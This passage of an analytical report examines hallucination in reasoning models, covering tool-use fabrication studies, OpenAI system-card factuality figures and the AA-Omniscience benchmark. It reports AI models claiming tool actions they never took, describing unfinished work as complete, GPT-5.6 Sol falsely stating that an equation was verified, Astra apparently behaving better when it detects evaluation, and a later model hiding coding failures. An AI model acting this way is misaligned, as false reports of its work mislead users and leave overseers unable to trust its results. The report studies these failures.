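A model can also claim actions it never took, as o3 did when it described running code on a laptop. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with software tools. They wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools, then gave the model either no tools or a single irrelevant one. The only honest response was that the tool was unavailable. When one request named a tool for finding the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

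With no tools available, the ordinary model hallucinated on 34.8% of the requests. After reinforcement learning on tasks that required reasoning and tools, the rate was 90.2%. The rate also rose over the course of training when the researchers instead trained the same model on school mathematics without tools. This suggests that the increase is not only an effect of rewarding tool use, which might lead a model to try to use tools everywhere.

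Yin and colleagues also repeated the tool training without asking the model to reason first. The hallucination rate then rose only from 34.8% to 41.4%, so they concluded that the increase has more to do with reasoning than with reinforcement learning in general. The comparison is not quite fair, because the model also learned much less without reasoning. Its score on the tool tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the version that reasoned. If hallucinations had risen in proportion to the score, the reasoning version's hallucination rate would have risen by about 25 percentage points, but it rose by 55. More effective training might therefore account for a large part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

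Telling the trained model not to use tools it did not have lowered its hallucination rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the score on the tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues describe this trade-off as unavoidable, but two attempted remedies are too few to support that conclusion. They did not try adding tasks with missing tools to the reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues used a similar approach successfully, with a smaller loss in performance.

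### How strong the case against reinforcement learning is

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed 58 sources and found no comparison in which one specific change, with everything else held equal, improved a model's reasoning and also made it less factually reliable. The sources usually changed several things at once, such as the data and the reward, or measured something other than factual reliability. Yu and colleagues say this leaves the question open and does not show that reasoning training is harmless. They want an experiment that starts from one model, assigns different rewards at random, and keeps the data and computing budget the same.

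Their verdict seems right for the recall of facts, where the results for R1 are mixed. The evidence that reasoning training makes models more willing to answer is stronger. In both Song and colleagues' experiments and the Tülu 3 tests, models declined less often after reinforcement learning on problems that have answers, and Yu and colleagues consider it reasonably well supported that rewards favour answering. However, the result depends on what the training rewards, and it comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters.

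### Thinking for longer

Researchers can test the effect of longer reasoning without retraining a model by changing how much it writes before it answers. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With more reasoning, the model solved more of the answerable mathematics problems. On the unanswerable ones, it abstained no more often in one dataset and less often in another. The distilled R1 model behaved similarly, but results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

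*PhantomBench*, by contrast, found less hallucination at a higher reasoning setting in the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The benchmark asks about made-up things such as the "Battle for Wagner" and counts any response that does not abstain as a hallucination. Averaged over four types of question, the model hallucinated on about 47% of questions about made-up terms at its low reasoning setting and 29% at its medium setting. These rates exclude cases in which the model never reached a final answer, and at the medium setting it often ran out of space. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the exclusion of hard questions.

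The same caution applies to the benchmark's finding that reasoning models hallucinate more. The benchmark did not compare matched pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models, and one non-reasoning model, Gemma 3 12B, hallucinated more than both open reasoning models, at about 69% on made-up terms.

*HalluWorld* tested newer commercial models on simple grid-based game worlds, chess positions and records of work in a computer terminal. In the game worlds, the amount of thinking hardly affected hallucination rates. GPT-5.5's rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 7.2% without thinking and between 7.7% and 8.1% with it. The results were very different on the other two tasks, and the table shows them with thinking switched off and at its medium setting.

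| Model and task | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, game worlds | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5, chess | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5, terminal records | 13.6% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, game worlds | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chess | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, terminal records | 20.8% | 17.8% |

The large gains in chess partly reflect the set-up. Models that were not thinking had only 256 tokens for their whole response, which left little room to work out a position, while thinking models had about 16,000. *HalluWorld* also counts any false claim about the board as a hallucination, including what many people would call a miscalculation, which working through the moves naturally prevents.

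Thinking made some answers worse. In the game worlds, Sonnet's error rate on questions about cause and effect rose from 19.7% without thinking to 27.1% at the maximum setting. *HalluWorld* suggests that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to invent intermediate events. However, Sonnet made fewer errors about cause and effect in chess and in the terminal records when it was thinking, so this is not a general rule.

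Evidence on how longer thinking affects answers to plain factual questions is more limited. Yu and colleagues describe one study in which extra computation helped a model recall more facts, and another in which hallucination rose and fell irregularly as the computation budget grew, partly because the budget changed how often the models attempted an answer. Together, these experiments do not support a general claim that longer thinking causes hallucination. Longer thinking helps when the model can work out the answer from the information it has, but it is much less dependable when the correct response is that there is no answer.

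### Finished commercial models

Outsiders cannot run a before-and-after test on a model such as o3, because they lack access to the version that preceded its reasoning training. Turning off GPT-5.5's thinking does not recreate such a version, because any effects of the training remain in the model. The available evidence therefore comes from comparing separate products, and it shows no general increase in false answers.

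In an exception to Li and Ng's main finding, OpenAI's o1 was more truthful than GPT-4o on all three of their tests, scoring 62.4% against 59.0% on TruthfulQA, 70.2% against 62.6% on HaluEval and 56.0% against 53.1% on HalluQA. In *AbstentionBench*, o1 was better than GPT-4o at abstaining on some questions with false premises, but not overall. In *PhantomBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial reasoning model, hallucinated on about 14% of questions about made-up terms, well below the rates of the open reasoning models.

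Invented tool use is the clearest sign that reasoning training still increases hallucination in large models. With no tools available, Yin and colleagues measured hallucination rates of 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17.6% for R1. Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, had a rate of 1.0% in its ordinary version and 4.4% in its thinking version. The largest Qwen3 model had rates of 3.7% without thinking and 6.1% with it. The reasoning version had the higher rate in all three pairs, but the differences are far smaller than the jump from 34.8% to 90.2% in the 7B model. The test had 296 requests, so Kimi's increase was from 3 invented uses to 13.

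Newer models also still have difficulty declining to answer. In *HalluWorld*'s terminal records, GPT-5.5 at its medium thinking setting made errors on 23.1% of the questions that tested whether it could recognise the limits of the evidence, but on no more than 3% of any other type. Its error rate on these questions was 19.2% without thinking, and 15.7% and 21.4% at the two highest settings. Each figure is based on only about a hundred questions, so the differences between settings could be due to chance, but GPT-5.5 got at least one in seven wrong at every setting.

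## Factual errors in ChatGPT answers from GPT-4o to GPT-6

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published figures on how often ChatGPT gives false answers to everyday questions, which tests built from hard questions do not measure. GPT-5 uses a router to choose between a fast model, gpt-5-main, which replaced GPT-4o, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which replaced o3. The figures therefore also show whether o3's problems persisted in its successor.

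### Measuring errors in real conversations

OpenAI gave the models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let them browse the web. A model grader, which could also search the web, picked out the factual claims in each answer and checked them for minor and major errors. The claim-level rate counts both minor and major errors, while the response-level rate counts only major ones.

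The people who rechecked the grader's work agreed with it 75% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the results below, in which the grader rejected at most 13% of any model's claims. If the rechecked sample was representative, people must have rejected at least 12% of all the claims after the grader had accepted them. That would be odd, because OpenAI found that people tended to miss errors the grader caught. It is more likely that the sample contained unusually many doubtful claims and that agreement on ordinary ones was higher.

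A grader that rejects 4.5% of a model's claims cannot be wrongly rejecting much more than 4.5% of the true ones, but the results don't limit how many false claims it accepts. If it missed half of the false claims, the true error rates could be about twice the published ones. Comparisons between models would still hold as long as it missed the same share for each. The models and the grader also search the same web, so a false page could mislead both.

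### The GPT-5 results

The first three columns of figures below come from the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in OpenAI's GPT-5 card. The last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | about 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | about 0.6 |
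| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | about 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | about 0.3 |

o3 and GPT-4o had almost the same error rates, so people who used o3 with search for everyday questions were probably no worse off than with GPT-4o, but no better off either. The large improvement came with gpt-5-thinking, which had a major error in 78% fewer answers than o3. gpt-5-main had 44% fewer than GPT-4o.

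A model can make fewer errors by saying less, just as it can on short questions by declining to answer. Saying less explains little of gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3, because it made about 70% fewer wrong claims per answer but only about 6% fewer correct ones. It may explain more of gpt-5-main's improvement over GPT-4o, where wrong claims fell by about 38% and correct ones by 13%.

The response-level rate excludes answers whose only errors are minor, and there may be many of these. gpt-5-thinking made between seven and eight claims per answer, and 4.8% of its answers contained a major error. If its errors were scattered at random, about 29% of its answers would contain at least one error, major or minor. The true figure is probably lower because errors cluster, but the 4.8% rate is still a poor guide for users who care about small mistakes.

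### Long answers with and without search

OpenAI also tested the models on two public sets of prompts that call for long answers. LongFact contains requests for detailed accounts of broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places, and FActScore contains requests for biographies of notable people. o3 graded the answers by first listing the relevant claims in each one. Separate copies of o3 then used a browser to check the claims in batches of ten and marked each claim true, false or unsure.

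The claim-level error rates below come from two more charts in OpenAI's card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. OpenAI tested GPT-4o and gpt-5-main only with browsing off.

| Model | Concepts, off | Concepts, on | Objects, off | Objects, on | Biographies, off | Biographies, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | – | 1.1% | – | 5.6% | – |
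| gpt-5-main | 0.8% | – | 1.3% | – | 6.9% | – |
| o3 | 5.9% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 5.1% | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 3.1% | 9.6% | 4.1% | 37.7% | 5.1% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 7.8% | 2.1% |

gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3, as OpenAI emphasised, but o3 was an unusually weak model to compare it with. Without browsing, o3's error rate was between four and seven times that of the older GPT-4o. gpt-5-thinking did slightly worse than GPT-4o on both parts of LongFact and better on biographies. So in long answers from memory, much of GPT-5's improvement reversed a decline that had come with o3. The charts do not show how many claims each model made, though, and o3 may have had more errors partly because it included more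 obscure details.

The GPT-5 models seem to have become much better than o3 at leaving out what they are unsure of. Greater knowledge does not explain the gap in error rates. gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models, got only 11% of SimpleQA questions right, against 54% for o3, yet its biographies had a third of o3's error rate. A model that knows little can still write an accurate biography by omitting uncertain facts, because the user does not specify which facts it should contain.

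Browsing helped most with biographies, where it reduced o3's error rate from 24.2% to 5.7% and o4-mini's from 37.7% to 5.1%. It helped less with broad concepts, where o4-mini did slightly worse with browsing than without. With browsing, gpt-5-thinking's error rate was 1% or less on these prompts, compared with 4.5% in ordinary conversations. The gap may exist because real users ask harder questions or because the two graders differ in strictness.

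### GPT-5.2 and the break in the series

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2, which the company released that December. It again used representative conversations and a grader with web access, and described the new reasoning model as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. The news site Aigazine gives these rates from the card:

| | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
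|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Answers with a major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |

The response-level rates are consistent with OpenAI's product announcement *Introducing GPT-5.2*, which reported that GPT-5.2 gave 30% fewer answers with errors than GPT-5.1. That figure sounds more impressive than the card's wording partly because GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5. GPT-5.2's response-level rate was only 1.5 percentage points lower than GPT-5's, a difference that could easily be due to chance even with 1,000 answers from each model. The 30% figure also comes from tests at the maximum reasoning setting, which most people don't use in ChatGPT.

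The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) cites a different set of figures, which Mashable took from OpenAI's documents: 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2. These are probably response-level rates without browsing, because the post says GPT-5.2's rate was lower with browsing. If so, GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 without browsing but worse with it, and either set of figures alone would give a misleading picture of the trend.

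OpenAI also reported a hallucination rate below 1% with browsing in each of five fields: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. These rates are consistent with the overall rates only if they are shares of claims rather than answers, so the share of legal answers with an error could be well above 1%.

In August, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of claims by GPT-5's reasoning model were wrong and that 4.8% of its answers contained a major error. In December, it reported rates of 1.1% and 7.3%. OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model, but an update is unlikely to have cut the first rate by three-quarters while raising the second by half, so the prompts or the grading must have changed too. For example, if the later grader split each answer into many more claims, the share of wrong claims could drop without any answer getting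 better. If answers still had only seven or eight claims each, as in the August test, an error rate of 1.1% could produce major errors in 7.3% of answers only if nearly every error was major and occurred in a different answer.

Joining the two sets of results into one line therefore misrepresents progress. The claim-level rate appears to fall sixteenfold, from 12.7% for o3 in August to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 in December. But o3's rate was 2.8 times that of gpt-5-thinking within the August card, and GPT-5's was 1.4 times that of GPT-5.2 within the December card, which together give an improvement of about fourfold. At the response level, a single line understates the improvement, showing about fourfold when the comparisons within each card multiply to about sixfold. Even these combined figures are rough, because they assume that an improvement on one set of prompts would carry over to the other.

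### Conversations that users flagged

In 2026, OpenAI began to rely more on conversations that it expected to cause errors. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a site that tracks companies' claims, lists two of OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model that became ChatGPT's default. GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Claimer cautions that such results depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

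OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) measures hallucinations using only conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI removed identifying details, had the new models respond to the conversations, and measured how often they made any factual error and how often they repeated the reported one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often.

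A month later, OpenAI put an updated version of Sol into ChatGPT and tested it on three sets of prompts, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes as factuality-heavy conversations, user-flagged conversations, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had rates over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets.

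Between July and August, OpenAI changed both the version of Sol it tested and the model it compared Sol with, which may partly explain why Sol's improvement looks far larger in August. It also ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, to reflect the vast majority of use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, returns to testing only on flagged conversations. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported errors, with the greatest improvement at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, uses the same test and reports the same pattern for these two cheaper models compared with their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

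| Card | Conversations tested | Errors counted in the response-level rate | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Representative | Major | gpt-5-thinking 78% lower than o3 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Representative | Major | On par with predecessors or slightly better |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Flagged by users | Any | Sol slightly lower than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Three difficult sets | Any | Sol roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant |
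| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged by users | Any | Astra substantially lower than GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI changed the conversations it tests on and also changed the response-level rate to count any error instead of only major ones. Both changes would raise a newer model's published rate even if its answers were no worse. OpenAI warns that the rates on flagged conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

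Testing a new model on flagged conversations shows whether it still makes mistakes that bothered users. But a conversation enters the set only if the user noticed the mistake, so the set leaves out falsehoods convincing enough that nobody reported them. The selection can also favour new models. Suppose two models each get a tenth of questions wrong, with no errors in common. On the questions that the first model got wrong, the second would get every question right. OpenAI's comparisons have this bias to the extent that the flagged conversations came from the older model or from closely related models that make the same mistakes.

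The July card also reports a test on more typical traffic. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write new final answers to past ChatGPT conversations, then used another model to look for misbehaviour, partly by reading Sol's chain of thought. Sol concealed uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 did in the same simulation, and misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often. OpenAI described the overall rate of fabricated facts as very low, but said its judge was less precise in this category. The test is closer to ordinary use than the flagged conversations are, but it mainly measures dishonesty, so it might miss honest mistakes such as a wrong date.

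### Inventing results when a tool or image is missing

A model can also make things up because something it needs is missing. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5 system card that o3 sometimes invented actions, as Transluce had reported, and described unfinished tasks as complete. Earlier models also made up information when a search tool failed, or answered questions about an image that the user had not attached.

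To reduce this, OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In some coding tasks, the model lacked network access or hardware that it needed. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the model's browsing tool, made it return error codes, or removed essential content from the user's request. Song and colleagues similarly restored abstention in small open models by adding unanswerable problems to their training.

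OpenAI then compared gpt-5-thinking with o3. The missing-image test used CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the charts removed.

| Share of responses classed as deceptive | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% |
| Image missing | 87% | 9% |
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

These tests closely resemble the training, so they mainly show that the model learned what OpenAI taught it. *AbstentionBench* covers a much wider range of unanswerable questions, so it is a better test of whether the training generalized. The share of these questions on which the model abstained rose from 44% for o3 to 53% for gpt-5-thinking, a far smaller improvement than on the other tests.

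Much of the progress on missing images did not last. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI split the test into prompts that demanded a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", and prompts that allowed an explanation. On the strict prompts, GPT-5.1 answered without the image 34.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 88.8%. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over abstaining, but that can only be part of the reason, because the rate on the lenient prompts also rose, from 34.1% to 54%. The rate with broken browsing tools hardly changed, from 9.4% to 9.1%.

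Over the same period, the share of real ChatGPT traffic that OpenAI's monitors flagged as deceptive fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. The monitors checked the model's chain of thought for problems including invented facts and citations, false reports about tools, and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. Few users forget to attach an image and also demand a bare number, so GPT-5.2 could be more honest than GPT-5.1 in general use but much worse in this situation. A company that automatically feeds scanned documents to the model and requires a number back might encounter this often.

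The problem also appeared in more advanced work. In one case during internal use at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although OpenAI found that the model knew this was false. When someone challenged the result, Sol found that the script had simply inserted the expected answer.

When search was unavailable, the GPT-6 models failed to say so much less often than the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI found that, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra and nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna. In coding tasks chosen to tempt the models into false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. However, some of Astra's good behaviour may occur only in tests. In simulated coding work, its reasoning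 showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, along with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to Owen's *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (2026), the technology site The New Stack reported that OpenAI's own tests found the new model twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen notes that the headline does not name the comparison model, and advises users to run the tests themselves before accepting that a task is done.

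## AA-Omniscience: declining to answer instead of guessing

OpenAI's system cards compare only OpenAI's models, but AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that the company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, tests models from many developers on the same hard factual questions. Artificial Analysis gives the models no access to search and tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. At launch, nearly every model gave more wrong answers than right ones. By September 2026, the best models gave over 40 more right answers than wrong ones per 100 questions, but some of the most knowledgeable models still guessed on most of the questions they could not answer correctly.

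### Questions and scoring

The benchmark had 6,000 questions at launch, on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write the questions from sources such as official documentation, then revise or remove the ambiguous ones. For example, several cases fit the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", so GPT-5 changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team also tried each question on models from many labs to keep the set difficult. As with SimpleQA, the error rates are therefore mainly useful for comparing models.

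Artificial Analysis tests models without search partly because a model needs some knowledge to search well. Its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools). A model that has not learned the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

A model grader marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a statement that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of answers in these four groups, in that order, the three scores are:

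accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A model gets 0 if it is right as often as it is wrong, or if it declines every question.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% and an accuracy of 54%. Out of every 100 questions, it got 54 right and about 40 wrong (88% of the remaining 46), and it declined or partly answered about six.

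### The first results

Claude 4.1 Opus led the 36 models in the launch paper with a score of 4.8, and only two others, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Gemini 3 Pro, released later that month, took first place with 13, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It led because it answered more questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was the same as that of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

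The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, and the last one leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | about 31% | about 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | about 50% |
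| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | about 40% | about 43% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of these models, but its answers were the least likely to be correct. It declined more than half of the questions, and most of the answers it did give were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's answers were the most likely to be correct, even though it had the highest hallucination rate. The hallucination rate alone was therefore a poor basis for choosing a model whose answers would usually be right.

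The hallucination rate shows how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, and it varied widely between models with similar knowledge. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 got about 10 more questions wrong out of every 100. Among models with public weights, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones got more questions right but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B guessed less than Kimi K2 Thinking, so it had a better net score even though it is older, smaller and generally less capable.

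### Progress during 2026

In the next table, "about" marks a calculated figure. For most rows, the share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score.

| Date | Benchmark version | Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | about 40% | 13 | 88% |
| March 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | about 22% | 33 | about 49% |
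| April 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | about 37% | 20 | about 86% |
| August 2026 | 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | about 22% | 43 | about 63% |
| September 2026 | 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | about 24% | 43 | about 73% |
| Autumn 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about 69% |
| Autumn 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | 11% |

Google made the clearest improvement early in the year. In March, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a net score of 33, compared with 16 for Gemini 3 Pro. The share of wrong answers fell from about 40% to about 22%, while the share of right answers fell only one point, from 56% to 55%. If the new model had declined more questions at random, its share of right answers would have dropped to about 31%. The new model was therefore either very good at picking out the questions it would get wrong, or it had learned enough new facts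 to replace the right answers it withheld. Both models received the same questions and the same instruction about admitting ignorance, so the difference lies in the models themselves, most likely in their training.

Gemini 3 Pro's scores had also risen slightly since its release, from 54% to 56% for accuracy and from 13 to 16 for the net score, possibly because Artificial Analysis replaced the grading model during the first half of 2026. It switched graders again in August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' scores on its overall index of AI capability moved by less than a point. A difference of two or three points between scores from different months therefore means little, even within version 1.

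OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, guessed more often than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of declining to answer. In April, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard showed GPT-5.5 with the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20. Out of every 100 questions, it got two more right than Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 15 more wrong.

xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on the same leaderboard, at 17%. It was not among the top three by net score, so its net score was at most 20, and it follows from the formulas that it got no more than about 32% of the questions right. It was far more cautious than GPT-5.5, but a user would have had to give up at least 25 right answers per 100 questions for that caution.

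Anthropic's models improved mainly through higher accuracy. When Claude Fable 5 set a record net score in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed it to high accuracy rather than few hallucinations. In August, Artificial Analysis listed the model with 65% accuracy, which means it gave about as many wrong answers as Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 more right ones per 100 questions. However, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in Fable 5's place, so the score reflects both models.

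The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did, and that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% even though its net score improved by 7. The rate may be higher at some settings. The August leaderboard listed Opus 5 with an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37 at maximum effort, which implies a hallucination rate of about 62%.

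Such an increase can come partly from the formula. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30, for a hallucination rate of 40% (20 of 50). If its developer then teaches it the answers to 10 of the questions it used to decline, the rate rises to 50% (20 of 40), even though the model answers more questions correctly and makes no more mistakes than before.

### Version 1.1

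By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led version 1 with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The next month, Artificial Analysis revised the question set. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected those that were ambiguous or had errors.

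Most models score lower on the new set for this reason, but Claude Fable 5.1 went up from 43 to 46. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, and there is no fixed conversion between them. Removing easy questions should affect accuracy and the net score more than the hallucination rate, because the hallucination rate is calculated only over questions the model did not answer correctly. But the new and corrected questions can change all three scores.

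On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon with 11%. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November, are not among the leaders listed, and Artificial Analysis may not have published their results yet.

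The company also published a new sample of the questions. Across 86 models, average net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points, which shows that the sample is representative. It does not show that the sample will remain a fair test, because developers could not have trained on these questions before the company published them.

### The price of fewer wrong answers

Carbon's two published scores are enough to work out the rest of its results. If *x* is the share of questions it got right, its wrong answers make up 11% of the remainder, so

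*x* − 0.11 × (1 − *x*) = 0.54

This gives an *x* of about 0.59. Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and under 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered the other 37% or so. When it gave a definite answer, it was wrong about 7% of the time. Fable 5.1 was wrong about 24% of the time.

For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Carbon has the higher net score because a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might subtract only half a point for a wrong answer, which would give Fable 5.1 a score of about 57 and Carbon about 56. If a wrong answer subtracted three points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. Fable 5.1 may be the better choice for someone who can quickly check an answer, such as a programmer who can run a line of code, but Carbon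 is much safer for someone who has to trust the answer without checking it.

Argon probably gave up more right answers to reach its 4% hallucination rate. It is not among the top three, so its net score is at most 46 and its accuracy at most about 48%. Per 100 questions, it gave at least 10 fewer right answers than Carbon and only two or three fewer wrong ones. The two are different models, so some of the gap may be due to Argon's more limited knowledge. Still, its lower hallucination rate does not make it the better model for most purposes.

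The extreme case is MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. It had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard for September 2026. A model this small cannot store many of the obscure facts that the benchmark covers, so it almost certainly achieved this rate by declining to answer nearly every question. If it got 5% of the questions right, for example, it would have got about 1% wrong and declined or partly answered the other 94%. Its net score would be 4, which would have put it among the top four models in November 2025, even though it would be almost useless for answering questions.

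Artificial Analysis partly rewards this behaviour in its overall index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience is worth up to 10 points out of 100 and a low hallucination rate up to 5. A model that declined every question would get all 5 points for its low hallucination rate. With the same weights, GPT-5.5's April results would get about 6.4 points in total, even though it answered 57% of the questions correctly.

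### Limits of the benchmark

Artificial Analysis counts how often a model declines, but does not check whether the model could have answered. Carbon declined or partly answered 37% of the questions. It may have known nothing about them, or it might have got many of them right. Artificial Analysis could find out by rerunning the test and requiring an answer to every question. If it also collected a confidence score for each answer, it could compare models at the same coverage, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. Without such a test, Fable 5.1's higher accuracy does not prove that Fable 5.1 knows more than Carbon.

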